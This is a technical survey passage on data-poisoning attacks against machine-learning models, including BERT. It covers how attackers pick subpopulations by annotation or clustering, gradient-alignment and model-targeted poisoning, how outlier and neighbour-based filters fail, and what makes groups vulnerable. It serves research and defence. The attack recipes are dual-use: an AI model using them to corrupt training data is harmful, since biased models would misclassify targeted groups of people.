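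However, the conjecture as stated can't hold with one constant for all problems when labels are very noisy. Suppose an input has label 1 with probability 0.51 and label 0 otherwise. A majority vote needs about 4,100 clean examples to find the more likely label with 90% probability, and no learner that treats the two labels alike can do better. For a million training examples, $n/s$ is about 244. But the training set has about 20,000 more ones than zeros, and an attacker has to remove that lead to change the majority. Even an attacker who needs to succeed only half the time must add or remove about 10,000 examples on average, 41 times $n/s$. This ratio grows without limit as the probability of label 1 approaches 1/2.

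Wang and colleagues connect the two quantities through the total variation distance $v$ between two data distributions. They prove that a learner needs at least on the order of $1/v$ examples to tell the distributions apart, and that an attacker can make one look like the other by replacing a fraction $v$ of the data. When labels are reliable, $1/v$ examples are usually also enough. In the noisy case, the required number grows as $1/v^2$, so with $v$ at 0.02 the learner needs thousands of examples rather than 50. The conjecture therefore underestimates how much poison a learner can tolerate when it has a lot of data with noisy labels.

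No general proof of a corrected version seems to have appeared. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) cites the conjecture as proved for bijection uncovering and instance memorization. It also raises a concern about applying the conjecture to attacks on overall accuracy, because the conjecture lets the attacker choose a new set of poisoned examples for each test input, and one set may not be able to damage many inputs at once. A group attack avoids this problem to the extent that the learner treats the group's members alike, but an attack on many groups still needs enough poison to outweigh the clean examples in each group.

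## Attacks on subpopulations and attempts to filter them out

The group theorem assumes a learner that votes within known groups. Neural networks receive no list of groups, so Jagielski and colleagues also measured how much a simple attack damages them. The attacker picks a group and adds mislabelled examples from it to the training data.

### Choosing a group and poisoning it

*FeatureMatch* picks the group by annotation. Its filter function returns 1 for every example whose annotations exactly match the values the attacker chose, so the attacker could select Black women with a high-school education, for instance. The annotations may be columns of a table or notes that the attacker adds by hand, such as the colours of cars. The victim's model doesn't need them as input. In an experiment on photographs of faces, the attacker matched on race and age, but the network received only pixels. The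 chest X-ray attack by Kulkarni and colleagues also picked groups by annotation, and the bias persisted when they tested the networks on X-rays from other datasets.

*ClusterMatch* needs no annotations. The attacker trains a network on the auxiliary dataset, records its learned representation of each auxiliary example and compresses it to a few numbers (ten in the CIFAR-10 experiments). K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, then sorts the examples into 100 clusters. The attacker picks one cluster, and the filter function returns 1 for any input whose nearest cluster centre is that cluster's. The clusters don't always match a human category. For example, one cluster of faces contained mostly older white men, with a few exceptions.

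The choice of group also affects collateral damage. In a 2019 workshop version of the work, Jagielski and colleagues illustrate this with a linear classifier. An attack can shift the boundary to misclassify a group at the edge of the data without misclassifying other inputs, but it can't do this for a group in the middle.

The attacker poisons the group by drawing $\alpha m$ of its members from the auxiliary dataset and giving them all the same wrong label, whichever produces the highest loss. This works for images, text and tables because the attacker doesn't have to alter the inputs.

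### Gradient alignment as a measure of local sensitivity

A short calculation explains why mislabelled members of a group affect the others. Suppose training takes one gradient step of size $\eta$ on a poisoned example $x_p$ with the attacker's label $t$. The parameters move by $-\eta \nabla \ell(x_p, t)$, so the loss of a target $x$ with the label $t$ changes by approximately

$$-\eta\; \nabla \ell(x, t) \cdot \nabla \ell(x_p, t).$$

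If the two gradients point in similar directions, the step makes the attacker's label more likely at the target. The inner product therefore measures, to first order, how sensitive the prediction at $x$ is to the example $x_p$. He and Su measured the same kind of quantity with single training steps.

For a network with two labels and one output score $f$, the inner product equals

$$(1 - p_t(x))\,(1 - p_t(x_p))\;\nabla f(x) \cdot \nabla f(x_p),$$

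where $p_t$ is the probability that the network gives to label $t$. The first two factors are large when the network considers $t$ unlikely, as it does for correctly classified inputs. The last factor measures similarity. Suppose $p_t$ is 0.1 at both inputs and $\eta$ is 0.5. If the similarity is 1, the step raises the probability of the wrong label at the target from 0.10 to about 0.15. If the similarity is 0.1, it rises only to 0.104.

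In the last layer, $\nabla f(x)$ is the learned representation of $x$, so inputs with similar representations have similar gradients there. This makes them natural targets for a shared attack. The experiments fit this explanation. With a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, attacks on clusters of raw pixels caused an average target damage of 18.7% over the five worst-hit groups, compared with 32.7% for clusters from the last layer. Most of this increase was already present with clusters from the first layer, which gave 29.0%.

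An attacker who can't mislabel examples can try to imitate these gradients. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, make small changes to correctly labelled images so that their combined gradient points in the same direction as the gradient of a mislabelled target. The attack minimises

$$1 - \cos\Big(\nabla \ell(x, t),\; \sum_i \nabla \ell(x_i + \Delta_i, t)\Big)$$

over the changes $\Delta_i$, which are too small to alter what the images show. If the gradient of the whole training loss stays aligned with the target's gradient and the steps are small enough, every step of ordinary training also lowers the attacker's loss. Geiping and colleagues prove this, but they optimise the alignment for only one set of parameters and rely on it to carry over to the rest of training. A mislabelled copy of the target would be aligned at every set of parameters. With changes to 1% of CIFAR-10,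 the attack succeeded 90% of the time against newly trained 18-layer networks.

Jagielski and colleagues used this attack to test whether inputs in one cluster are easier to poison together. Each attack used 500 poisoned images and had 30 targets, which came either from one cluster or at random from one class. On average, the attack changed the model's predictions on 7.2% of the random targets and 13.4% of the clustered ones, a relative increase of 86%. The best attack on a cluster changed the predictions on 95% of its targets, and the best attack on random targets changed 30%.

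Gradient alignment may explain this. The poison's gradient can point in only one direction at a time, and the natural choice is the average of the targets' gradients. If 30 gradients have equal lengths and every pair has cosine similarity $c$, their average has cosine similarity $\sqrt{(1 + 29c)/30}$ with each of them. This is 0.72 for $c = 0.5$ and 0.29 for $c = 0.05$, so a poison aimed at dissimilar targets is poorly aligned with each one. But these attacks targeted fixed lists of images, so they aren't evidence that the damage spreads to unseen members of a cluster.

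### Damage across four datasets

In their main experiments, Jagielski and colleagues measured damage on unseen members of the subpopulation. The tasks were to sort CIFAR-10 images into ten classes, predict gender from UTKFace face images, classify IMDB film reviews as positive or negative, and predict income from the Adult census data. The victim had 25,000 examples for CIFAR-10, 7,000 for UTKFace and 12,500 for IMDB.

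The smallest network, used for the census data, had ten hidden units. The two largest were VGG-16, an image network with 134 million parameters, and BERT, a language model with 110 million. The team trained these two in two ways, either adjusting only the top of the network or *fine-tuning* all of it. The table shows the target damage from ClusterMatch in percentage points, averaged over the five worst-hit groups. The last column shows the damage to the single worst-hit group.

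| Data and network | Rate 0.5 | Rate 1 | Rate 2 | Worst group, rate 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census, small network | 19.1 | 34.3 | 36.7 | 37.5 |
| CIFAR-10, small network | 16.3 | 32.7 | 48.0 | 34.8 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16, fine-tuned | 29.4 | 61.6 | 62.7 | 73.8 |
| Faces, VGG-16, last layer only | 9.4 | 13.2 | 33.5 | 22.2 |
| Faces, VGG-16, fine-tuned | 24.4 | 38.5 | 43.2 | 50.0 |
| Reviews, BERT, top layers only | 1.4 | 2.9 | 6.1 | 4.9 |
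| Reviews, BERT, fine-tuned | 3.5 | 12.9 | 30.3 | 20.4 |

The loss of 73.8 points took about 144 poisoned images, or 0.6% of the victim's training set. But these are the worst-hit groups, and the team selected them using the same test examples used to report the results. Some groups have only a few dozen test members, so chance inflates the results. An attacker also wouldn't know in advance which group would be hit hardest.

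ClusterMatch usually did more damage than FeatureMatch. On the census data at a rate of 2, the five worst clusters lost an average of 36.7 points of accuracy, compared with 19.5 for the five worst annotated groups. Jagielski and colleagues call ClusterMatch "nearly always more effective", but at a rate of 1 the worst annotated group lost more than the worst cluster on both the census data (46.7 points) and the faces (40.0 points). The worst-hit group of faces was Latino and Middle Eastern people in one age bracket, for whom accuracy fell from 100% to 60%.

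Average collateral damage at a rate of 1 was between −0.3% and 2.9%. This is small compared with the target damage, but it applies to almost all inputs. On CIFAR-10 with the small network, each of the five groups makes up about 0.5% of the data, so a target damage of 32.7% adds 0.16 percentage points to the overall error. The collateral damage of 1.4% adds about 1.4 points, nearly nine times as much. For the fine-tuned VGG-16, the ratio is about three. Some of the collateral damage may be ordinary variation between training runs, since it was slightly negative for one of the BERT models. Either way, a typical attack in these experiments caused more errors outside the group than inside it, although the risk to any one outside input was small.

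The attacker also benefits from knowing the victim's architecture. When Jagielski and colleagues formed the clusters with a different network, ResNet-50, damage to the fine-tuned VGG-16 fell to about 15–16%. The damage hardly changed as the poisoning rate rose from 0.5 to 2, and it was only slightly greater for the worst group than the average for the ten worst. If the damage came mainly from poison outweighing clean examples, more poison should have increased it, so something else probably limited this attack.

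Altering the poisoned images can make them more effective. On the face dataset, with only the last layer trained, plain mislabelling at a rate of 1 caused an average target damage of 8.4% over ten groups. Adjusting the images by gradient alignment raised this to 15.5% and took 40 seconds per attack. Using an influence function, which also accounts for the curvature of the loss, raised it to 38.6% but took more than five hours. When all layers were trained, gradient alignment lowered the damage from 23.5% to 18.2%. This is presumably because the gradients change so much during training that those calculated at the starting parameters become inaccurate.

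Stronger attacks exist for simple models. Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, choose a classifier that makes the desired errors, then repeatedly add the example on which the current model's loss most exceeds that classifier's. Rose, Suya and Evans (2023), in *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, describe random mislabelling as relatively weak. A more skilled attacker could therefore probably cause more damage than the table shows.

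Attackers with more access can automate the choice of examples. In *(A)iSpy*, malicious code in the training software includes a detector that learns to recognise the chosen group, such as green cars, so the attacker can specify a target by name.

### What the poisoning rate measures

At a poisoning rate of $\alpha$, the poisoned fraction of the group's training examples is $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$, which is a third at a rate of 0.5, half at 1 and two thirds at 2. If the clean members all have the same label, most of the group's labels are wrong at any rate above 1. A learner that takes a majority vote within the group would then misclassify every member, but it would lose no accuracy at rates below 1. A nearest-neighbour learner with $k = 1$ would lose about $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$ of its accuracy on the group, since that is the chance that a new member's closest neighbour is poisoned.

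The fine-tuned VGG-16 lost 29, 62 and 63 points on CIFAR-10, close to the 33, 50 and 67 points that the nearest-neighbour learner would lose. BERT with only its top layers trained lost 6 points at a poisoning rate of 2, so it still classified most of the group correctly even though two thirds of the group's labels were wrong. It must have relied on information from other groups in the training set or from the text BERT was originally trained on. Target damage at a high poisoning rate therefore partly measures how local the learner is.

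Damage might also be low because a flexible network memorizes each poisoned example separately and leaves its predictions on the rest of the group unchanged, which Feldman's coupling condition rules out. An experimenter could identify the cause by checking whether the trained model gives the poisoned examples their wrong labels. If it does, the poison has affected the model but hasn't spread; otherwise, other data has outweighed the poison.

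Damage at rates below 1 is harder to explain by voting. In the 2019 experiments on the census data, Jagielski and colleagues added 10 poisoned examples to a cluster with 30 clean ones, and accuracy there fell from 100% to 64% even though the clean examples were still in the majority. But a cluster isn't uniform, and poisoned examples may outnumber clean ones in part of it. Data from other groups can also help the attacker if it supports the wrong label.

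An experiment on an acoustic vehicle classifier seems to be an example of this. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) reports that changing 48 training labels from "truck" to "car" made the model classify 95.7% of trucks as cars. Trucks made up about 3% of roughly 9,600 training examples, so about five in six trucks were still labeled correctly. Presumably, trucks sound enough like cars that when some of them are mislabeled, the far more numerous car recordings shift the decision boundary and leave most trucks on the car side.

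*Poisoned Acoustics* also reports that overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%, although it should have fallen by about 2.9 points if the model had recognised the trucks before the attack. Either the model already misclassified many of them, or gains on other classes offset the loss.

### Filters that look for outliers

A *filter* tries to find poisoned examples and delete them before the final training run. Jagielski and colleagues tested four:

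- *TRIM* trains a model, deletes the examples with the highest loss, retrains on the rest and repeats the selection until it stops changing.
- *SEVER* does the same with a score based on gradients, deleting the examples that pull the parameters most strongly in an unusual direction.
- *Activation clustering* groups the training examples by their learned representations and deletes suspicious clusters.
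- *Spectral signatures* finds the direction in which the representations vary most and deletes the examples that lie farthest along it.

TRIM depends on poisoned examples having a higher loss than clean ones. Suppose a learner's predicted probabilities equal the label shares within the group. At a poisoning rate of $\alpha$, a clean member has a loss of $\ln(1+\alpha)$ and a poisoned one has a loss of $\ln(1 + 1/\alpha)$. These are 0.41 and 1.10 at a rate of 0.5, so TRIM would delete the poisoned examples first. At a rate of 1.5 they are 0.92 and 0.51, and TRIM would delete the clean examples first. For this learner, the order reverses when poisoned examples begin to outnumber clean ones in the group, which is also when the attack succeeds in changing the predicted label.

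Jagielski and colleagues demonstrate this failure with logistic regression on artificial data. Each of three groups has 20 clean examples, and the attacker adds 30 poisoned ones to the second. The poisoned model fits the poisoned examples because they are now the majority in that group, so TRIM flags the group's clean examples as poisoned and deletes them. Retraining the model without them makes the damage worse.

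The filters did better on real data than this example suggests. The table below averages the results for four groups of faces, with only the last layer of VGG-16 trained. Jagielski and colleagues gave both filters the exact number of poisoned examples, which a real defender wouldn't know.

| Poisoning rate | No filter | TRIM | SEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13.0 | 2.3 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 19.0 | 13.8 | 9.3 |
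| 2 | 33.0 | 12.3 | 17.5 |

Both filters lowered the average target damage at every rate, even when the poison outnumbered the clean examples two to one. A network with a single trainable layer relies heavily on data from outside the group, so the poisoned examples can keep a high loss even when they outnumber the clean examples within it. But the results varied widely between groups. At a rate of 2, TRIM reduced the damage from 48% to −2% in one group and raised it from 24% to 26% in another. On the film reviews, TRIM had no effect when only BERT's top layers were trained, and reduced the damage by about 8 points when all the layers were trained.

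The other two filters, designed to find backdoors, did worse. On the faces, activation clustering deleted all of the roughly 40 poisoned examples in the attacked cluster, but it deleted about 1,800 examples in total, around a quarter of the training set. Target damage fell only from 22.2% to 18.8%, and collateral damage was 3.8%. On the film reviews, spectral signatures deleted 15% of the training set and caught 13.3% of the poison, slightly less than random deletion would have caught. A backdoor's trigger makes the poisoned inputs resemble one another and differ from everything else, whereas the poisoned inputs in a subpopulation attack are ordinary members of the group with wrong labels.

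Filters have also had mixed results outside image and text classification. *Spattack*, which attacks groups of recommender system users, succeeded completely against some standard defences and failed completely against others.

### Filters that compare neighbours' labels

If only the labels are wrong, a filter could compare each label with those of nearby examples. In *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019) find the $k$ nearest neighbours of every training example in a network's learned representation. They delete the example if its label isn't the most common label among those neighbours. Against attacks on single images, this caught 799 of 800 poisoned examples in one experiment and all 510 in another, while deleting 0.6% and 4.3% of the clean images, respectively.

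Peri and colleagues expect the filter to work if $k$ is more than twice the number of poisoned examples. If $p$ poisoned examples sit together among correctly labelled ones, each has at most $p - 1$ neighbours that share its wrong label, and the others outvote them once $k$ exceeds $2p$. With a smaller $k$, a tight cluster of poisoned examples can pass the filter because most of each one's neighbours may share its wrong label. A defender doesn't know $p$, so Peri and colleagues recommend setting $k$ to between one and two times the number of examples in the largest class.

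The same arithmetic applies to clean data. Suppose a rare group has $m$ correctly labelled examples that lie among inputs with a different label, such as a few unusual water birds among land birds. If $k > 2m$, the filter deletes the whole group. A filter that always removes 40 clustered poisons must use more than 80 neighbours, so it also deletes every clean group of this kind with 40 members or fewer. Feldman argues that a learner must fit such examples to be accurate on rare cases.

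Subpopulation attacks create a further difficulty because the poison lies among the clean members of the attacked group. If the poisoned examples outnumber the clean ones and $k$ is small enough for all the neighbours to come from the group, the vote tends to favour the attacker's label and the filter deletes clean examples. A larger $k$ brings in neighbours from outside the group, which helps if they have the group's true label but makes things worse if they have the attacker's. Peri and colleagues tested only attacks on single images and found that the filter missed more poison when the target's class was rare. Duplicating the rare class's examples fixed this, but a defender can't do the same for a rare group inside a class without knowing which examples belong to it.

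Neighbour-based filters still do well against attacks whose poison forms a recognisable pattern. In *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models*, Gulciftci and Gursoy (2025) used distances between examples to detect an attack on overall accuracy that places its poison close together near the average of a class. Two of their four filters caught all the poison without deleting clean data. Gulciftci and Gursoy didn't test attacks on subpopulations, where the poison is spread out like the targeted group.

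### Poison and rare groups look alike

Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Like Oil and Water*, measured how filters treat rare groups in Waterbirds, a set of 4,795 training images in which most land birds appear on land and most water birds on water. The rarest group is water birds on land. The attacker took pictures of land birds on land, labelled them as water birds and added enough to make up 2% of the training set.

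A filter called EPIc, which repeatedly deletes examples whose gradients are unlike any others, removed nearly all the poison, but it also removed examples from the rarest group at a similar rate. Accuracy on the worst-performing group was 55.3%, compared with 59.1% when the filter could not delete rare examples. Overall accuracy was above 94% in both cases, so a developer who checked only that figure would not have noticed the difference.

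EPIc held the attack's effect to 0.2%, but this is weak evidence that EPIc can stop a subpopulation attack. The attacked group supplies most of the training set, so poisoning 2% of the whole set gives a poisoning rate of only about 0.03 within the group. In other runs, a rate this low also did almost no damage unless something amplified it.

Methods that help rare groups can also strengthen poisoning attacks. *Just Train Twice* trains a first model, finds the examples it gets wrong and repeats them many times when training a second model. On Waterbirds, it selected 94.6% of the rarest group and 98.2% of the poison. The attack's effect rose to 31.4%, compared with 0.8% when Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues kept the poison out of the repeated set. Repetition raises the effective poisoning rate. For instance, if the second run repeats each selected example 100 times, the rate within the attacked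 group rises from about 0.03 to almost 0.5, even though the method also repeats some of the group's clean examples.

Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues also prove a result about two-label problems with few poisoned examples. If the first model gives one group's correct label an average probability of, say, 0.95, the highest of any group, then mislabelled copies of that group's members average 0.05 for their wrong label. If no group's mislabelled copies average as much as 0.95 for their wrong label, every honest group averages more than 0.05 for its correct label, so the poisoned copies are harder to fit than any honest group. When the probabilities also vary little within each group, a poisoned example very likely has a higher loss than an honest one.

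They conclude that a loss threshold can't separate poison from rare groups. This is true for a method that repeats every example above the threshold, because the poison has the highest losses and is repeated too. A filter that deletes only the examples with the very highest losses should remove the poison before any honest group. This stops working once the poison outnumbers the clean examples and the model has learned the attacker's label.

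### Using trusted data

A defender who filters using only the training set has to guess which labels are right. Trusted examples remove the need to guess if they cover the attacked group, but Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues note that the leading defences of this kind use only 10 to 1,000 of them. The defender must also obtain these examples. *How to Sift Out a Clean Data Subset* (2022) studies how to extract clean examples from a poisoned dataset and finds that relabelling 1,000 cats as dogs is much harder to counter than random label errors.

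A defender can also use trusted examples to detect an attack, and needs relatively few when checking each group separately. Suppose a model normally classifies 90% of a group correctly and an attack lowers this to 40%. The defender tests the model on ten trusted members of the group and raises an alarm if it gets six or fewer right. This test detects the attack about 95% of the time and gives a false alarm about 1% of the time. Checking 100 groups takes 1,000 trusted examples and produces about one false alarm.

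The check depends on the defender's groups being similar to the attacker's. If the attacked group makes up a tenth of one of the defender's clusters, the same attack lowers accuracy on that cluster by only 5 points, which ten examples are far too few to detect.

When several organisations pool their data, a defender can instead look for the source of the poison. *UTrace* (2024) uses gradients to score how much each data owner contributed to a known error. It combines the evidence from all of an owner's examples, which helps when no single example looks suspicious. In tests on subpopulation attacks, its accuracy changed little as the number of owners with poisoned data grew. However, it can only be used after someone notices an error.

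Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, argue that attacks on single inputs leave no trace in the overall distribution of the data, so defenders should identify the most vulnerable inputs in advance and protect those. Their measures rank inputs by vulnerability using only information from a cleanly trained model. A defender could use a similar ranking of groups to decide where to use a limited supply of trusted labels.

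## Why some groups and some models are easier to attack

When Jagielski and colleagues attacked ten groups in the census data at the same strength, some groups lost as much as 44 percentage points more accuracy than others. In the group theorem, only a group's own training labels determine how easy it is to attack. But experiments on linear classifiers and neural networks show that the data outside the group often matters more.

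### Measuring the difficulty of an attack

Rose and colleagues compared thousands of groups under one attack. Their victim was a linear support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier trained with the *hinge loss*. This loss is zero for an example that lies on the correct side of the boundary with some room to spare, and it grows steadily as the example moves towards the wrong side and beyond. They define *attack difficulty* as

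$$\frac{\text{size of the smallest successful poisoned set}}{\text{size of the clean training set}},$$

where an attack succeeds if the model misclassifies at least half of the group. In earlier trials they had required every member to be misclassified, and a few outliers then decided the result. Difficulty differs from the poisoning rate, which divides by the group's own clean examples. For a group that supplies 1% of the training set, a difficulty of 0.02 is a poisoning rate of 2.

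The first set of experiments used 1,430 artificial datasets, each with two classes of points in the plane. The datasets differ in how far apart the classes lie and how many labels are random. A clustering algorithm divided each dataset into 16 clusters, and the negative-label points in each cluster formed a group. The clean model already misclassified at least half of the points in 9,591 groups, which left 12,317 to attack. For the Adult census dataset, Rose and colleagues grouped low-income people by combinations of up to three attributes, such as occupation and sex, which gave 2,736 groups to attack.

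### Model-targeted poisoning

Nobody knows how few poisoned examples are enough to attack a real group successfully, so Rose and colleagues estimated the number with the model-targeted attack of Suya and colleagues. The attack adds examples one at a time to pull the model towards a *target model*, here a classifier that misclassifies the group. Each added example can lie anywhere in the input space and have either label.

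The number of poisoned examples an attack needs depends heavily on the choice of target model. For one group, Rose and colleagues needed 87 with a target model that fitted the clean data well and 647 with one that fitted it badly. The attack used the extra examples to reproduce the second model's errors outside the group. For each group, Rose and colleagues therefore tried several target models and chose ones with a low loss on the clean data. They then ran the attack again, using the model it had produced as the new target, and kept the smallest poisoned set that worked.

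Suya and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the number of poisoned examples, and a simplified version takes only a few lines. Let $\theta_c$ be the clean model, $\theta_t$ the target model and $L$ the total loss on the clean training set. Suppose that training on the clean data plus $p$ poisoned examples $q_1, \dots, q_p$ produces $\theta_t$. The learner minimizes the total loss, so $\theta_t$ must do at least as well as $\theta_c$ on the combined data:

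$$L(\theta_t) + \sum_{j=1}^{p} \ell(\theta_t, q_j) \;\le\; L(\theta_c) + \sum_{j=1}^{p} \ell(\theta_c, q_j).$$

Let $G$ be the largest amount by which the clean model's loss can exceed the target model's on any one example. Each poisoned example can then contribute at most $G$ in favour of the target model, which gives

$$p \;\ge\; \frac{L(\theta_t) - L(\theta_c)}{G}.$$

The numerator is the target model's extra loss on clean data, which the poison has to offset. The full theorem also includes the penalty on large weights and allows any other model in place of $\theta_c$, which can give a better bound.

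On three clusters in the census data, the attack came close to this limit. It brought the SVM's accuracy on each cluster to almost zero using 1,866, 2,097 and about 2,163 poisoned examples, 12% to 16% more than the minimum needed to reach the same model. These are large attacks, since the clean training set had 15,682 examples.

The bound applies to only one target model, and another model that misclassifies the group might take fewer poisoned examples to reach. Measured difficulty is therefore an upper limit on true difficulty, and with a weak attack it can be far too high. In one logistic regression experiment, 1,630 poisoned examples from an older attack left accuracy on a cluster at 95.8%, while the same number from the new attack reduced it to 0.5%.

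### The extra loss on clean data

The difficulty of attacking a group varied most when the model trained on clean data was accurate. In one poorly separated dataset, the hardest group that Rose and colleagues illustrate took 70 poisoned examples to attack, against 2,000 clean ones, a difficulty of 3.5%. In a well-separated dataset, difficulties ranged from about 5% to 36%.

An example in the interactive article *Poisoning Attacks and Subpopulation Susceptibility* suggests why poorly separated data is easy to attack. One artificial dataset has 2,000 random labels, of which 1,037 happen to be negative, so a model trained on the clean data predicts "negative" everywhere. A model that predicted "positive" everywhere would make only 74 more errors on that data, so an attacker has only a small difference in error to overcome.

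In well-separated data, groups at the edge can be easy to attack and groups in the middle are harder, as Jagielski and colleagues illustrate. One group in the middle of its class took more than 800 poisoned examples to attack.

Rose and colleagues tested four possible predictors of how hard a group is to attack: the clean model's accuracy on the group, its loss on the group, the group's size, and the extra loss on clean data of the best target model they had found. Only the extra loss correlated strongly with difficulty, both in the artificial datasets and in the census data. In one dataset, two groups were similar in size and lay at about the same distance from the boundary, and the clean model classified both perfectly, but one took half as many poisoned examples to attack as the other.

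Splitting the extra loss into two parts shows what it measures:

$$L(\theta_t) - L(\theta_c) = \underbrace{\text{extra loss inside the group}}_{\text{the attacker's aim}} + \underbrace{\text{extra loss outside the group}}_{\text{side effects}}.$$

The second part is zero if the model can change its answer for the group without changing its answers for other inputs. Otherwise, clean examples of those other inputs counteract the attack.

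Suppose a classifier on a line predicts "positive" to the right of a threshold and "negative" to the left, with the threshold chosen to minimize the 0–1 loss. Three tight groups of 20 negative examples lie to the left of the positive class. Moving the threshold past the nearest group adds 20 errors, so 21 poisoned examples are enough to change the prediction for that group. To reach the middle group, the threshold must pass the nearest one too, which adds 40 errors and takes 41 poisoned examples. The farthest group takes 61, although all three groups have the same size and perfect clean accuracy. A learner that voted separately within each group would need 21 poisoned examples for any of them.

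The group theorem is the special case with no side effects. Under the 0–1 loss, $G$ is 1 and the extra loss is the number of majority labels in the group minus the number of minority labels. Adding one example to the bound to break the tie gives the count from the corrected theorem.

Earlier theory gave a reason to expect this correlation. Suya and colleagues had proved that their attack converges faster when the target model's extra loss is smaller, and the lower bound contains the same quantity. The experiment mainly confirms that the theory holds well enough to rank real groups. Using this ranking requires constructing a target model for every group, and Rose and colleagues tested only linear SVMs.

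### Neighbours with the opposite label

Extra loss is abstract, so Rose and colleagues looked for a property of a group that someone could read directly from the data. Their groups in the census data contained only low-income people, but high-income people often have the same attributes. They call the fraction of positive labels among everyone with those attributes the group's *ambient positivity*.

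Among perfectly classified groups that each made up 1% to 2% of the training set, those with higher ambient positivity (the share of people with the group's attributes who have a high income) tended to be easier to attack. These high-income people already have the label that the attacker wants for the group. Suppose 20 low-income and 8 high-income people share some attributes, and the clean model predicts a low income for all of them. Changing that prediction to a high income adds 20 errors and removes 8, so under the 0–1 loss the attacker has to make up for 12 errors instead of 20.

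Ambient positivity only partly explains difficulty. Difficulty varied widely even among groups of similar size with ambient positivity between 0.2 and 0.3. Groups can also differ in difficulty when their descriptions give little reason to expect a difference. Two groups of women in clerical jobs differed only in their recorded relationship status, but the difficulty was 0.07 for those listed as "not in family" and 0.02 for those listed as "unmarried", or about 1,100 and 310 poisoned examples. The clean model classified both groups perfectly, and each made up slightly more than 1% of the training set.

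### Single inputs in neural networks

Attacks on single images suggest that some of this also holds for neural networks. *MetaPoison* (2020) reported that success varied greatly between photographs of planes, and depended more on the particular photograph than on the two classes involved. Xu and colleagues attacked 100 plane images from CIFAR-10, trying to get each one classified as each of the nine other classes, with 1% of the training set poisoned. The average success rate was 79%, but it varied widely between attacks. About 59% of the attacks succeeded in all eight training runs, while 17% succeeded in fewer than 40% of them.

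The trained model's confidence didn't predict which images were vulnerable. In one comparison, the attack succeeded 47% of the time on images with an average confidence of 0.9985 and 91% of the time on images with an average of 0.9999. Predictions during clean training were more informative. The network had classified the less vulnerable images correctly at nearly every stage of training, whatever its starting weights. It had been wrong more often on the more vulnerable ones before it settled on the right answer.

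Xu and colleagues also measured how far a single gradient step had to move a clean model's weights before the model gave the attacker's label. For most classes, a shorter distance went with more successful attacks, but the differences were modest, and the order was reversed for horses. The overall pattern resembles the finding on SVMs that the distance to a model that makes the desired error is a better guide to vulnerability than the model's performance on the target, which is a poor one.

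The training-history measure failed on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes with 500 training images each. Images that the network had often misclassified during training were sometimes the hardest to poison. Xu and colleagues attribute this to underfitting, because predictions fluctuate too much during training when a class has so few examples. Rare groups have even fewer, so the measure may be least reliable for them.

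### Larger models

Extra loss outside the group depends on the model as well as the data. A flexible model can bend its boundary around one group, while a linear classifier may be able to change its predictions for that group only by misclassifying others. Gupta and colleagues show this by poisoning one of several clusters of points in the plane. The boundary of a logistic regression model hardly moved, because clean clusters nearby held it in place, but a network with two layers of 300 units changed its predictions around the poisoned cluster.

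They then ran 1,626 poisoning experiments on three real datasets. The tasks were to predict income (Adult), recognize toxic internet comments (CivilComments), and predict gender from photographs of celebrities (CelebA). Annotations defined the groups, together with the correct label in the case of the comments, as in "nontoxic comments that mention Buddhists". The attacker flipped half of the group's existing labels at a poisoning rate of 1 and two thirds at a rate of 2. The table shows how much higher the average target damage was for the largest models than for the smallest.

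| Data | Models | Rate 1 | Rate 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Logistic regression and networks of several sizes | 82% | 89% |
| CivilComments | Four versions of BERT | 27% | 45% |
| CelebA | ResNets with 11 to 45 million parameters | 0% | 22% |

The average effect is clear on the first two datasets, but it doesn't hold for every group. At a rate of 2, DistilBERT was less accurate than the much smaller BERT Tiny on 21 of 32 groups of comments. If each group were a fair coin toss, DistilBERT would be less accurate on 21 or more of them about 6% of the time.

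Model size mattered most for medium-sized groups. On the 314 non-toxic training comments that mentioned Buddhists, the same attack caused target damage of 2% to BERT Tiny and 82% to BERT Medium. The models differed much less on larger groups. For the largest, the gap at a rate of 2 was only 2 percentage points for the comments and 1 point for the photographs. The attack did little damage to the smallest groups in any model, averaging 0.04 for the comments and 0.09 for the photographs.

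Gupta and colleagues suggest that damage also depends on how easily a model can tell from the input which group an example belongs to. In the Adult data, the attributes that define a group are part of the input, while a network has to infer age or hair colour from a photograph. For groups of about 3% of the training set, they report that the largest model suffered damage of up to 80% on Adult, compared with around 35% on the comments and 25% on the photographs. This comparison is weak evidence, because one group with only 2% of the comments suffered average damage of 79%.

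### The dispute over group size

These results seem to contradict one another. Under the group theorem, the smallest group is the easiest to attack. Rose and colleagues found no strong relationship between size and difficulty. Gupta and colleagues found that small groups were the hardest to damage, and concluded that attacks on small annotated groups appear infeasible.

Much of the conflict arises because the studies hold different things fixed. The theorem is about the number of poisoned examples an attack needs, which is also what Rose and colleagues measure. Gupta and colleagues set the amount of poison in proportion to the group's size and measure the damage, so a group of 100 receives a hundredth of the poison that a group of 10,000 does.

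A counting model that none of these papers contains can reproduce all three results. Suppose a learner minimizes the 0–1 loss, and changing its answer for one group forces it to make $R$ extra errors on other clean examples. If the group has $m$ clean examples that all have the same label, an attacker who adds examples needs

$$p = m + R + 1, \qquad \text{or a poisoning rate of} \qquad 1 + \frac{R+1}{m}.$$

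With $R = 100$, attacking a group of 20 takes 121 poisoned examples, a rate of about 6, while attacking a group of 2,000 takes 2,101, a rate of about 1.05. The small group needs far fewer examples but a much higher rate. If $R$ varies between groups by hundreds or thousands while most groups are small, then the number of examples needed depends mostly on $R$ and little on group size. The two groups of clerical workers are consistent with this, since they are similar in size but very different in difficulty.

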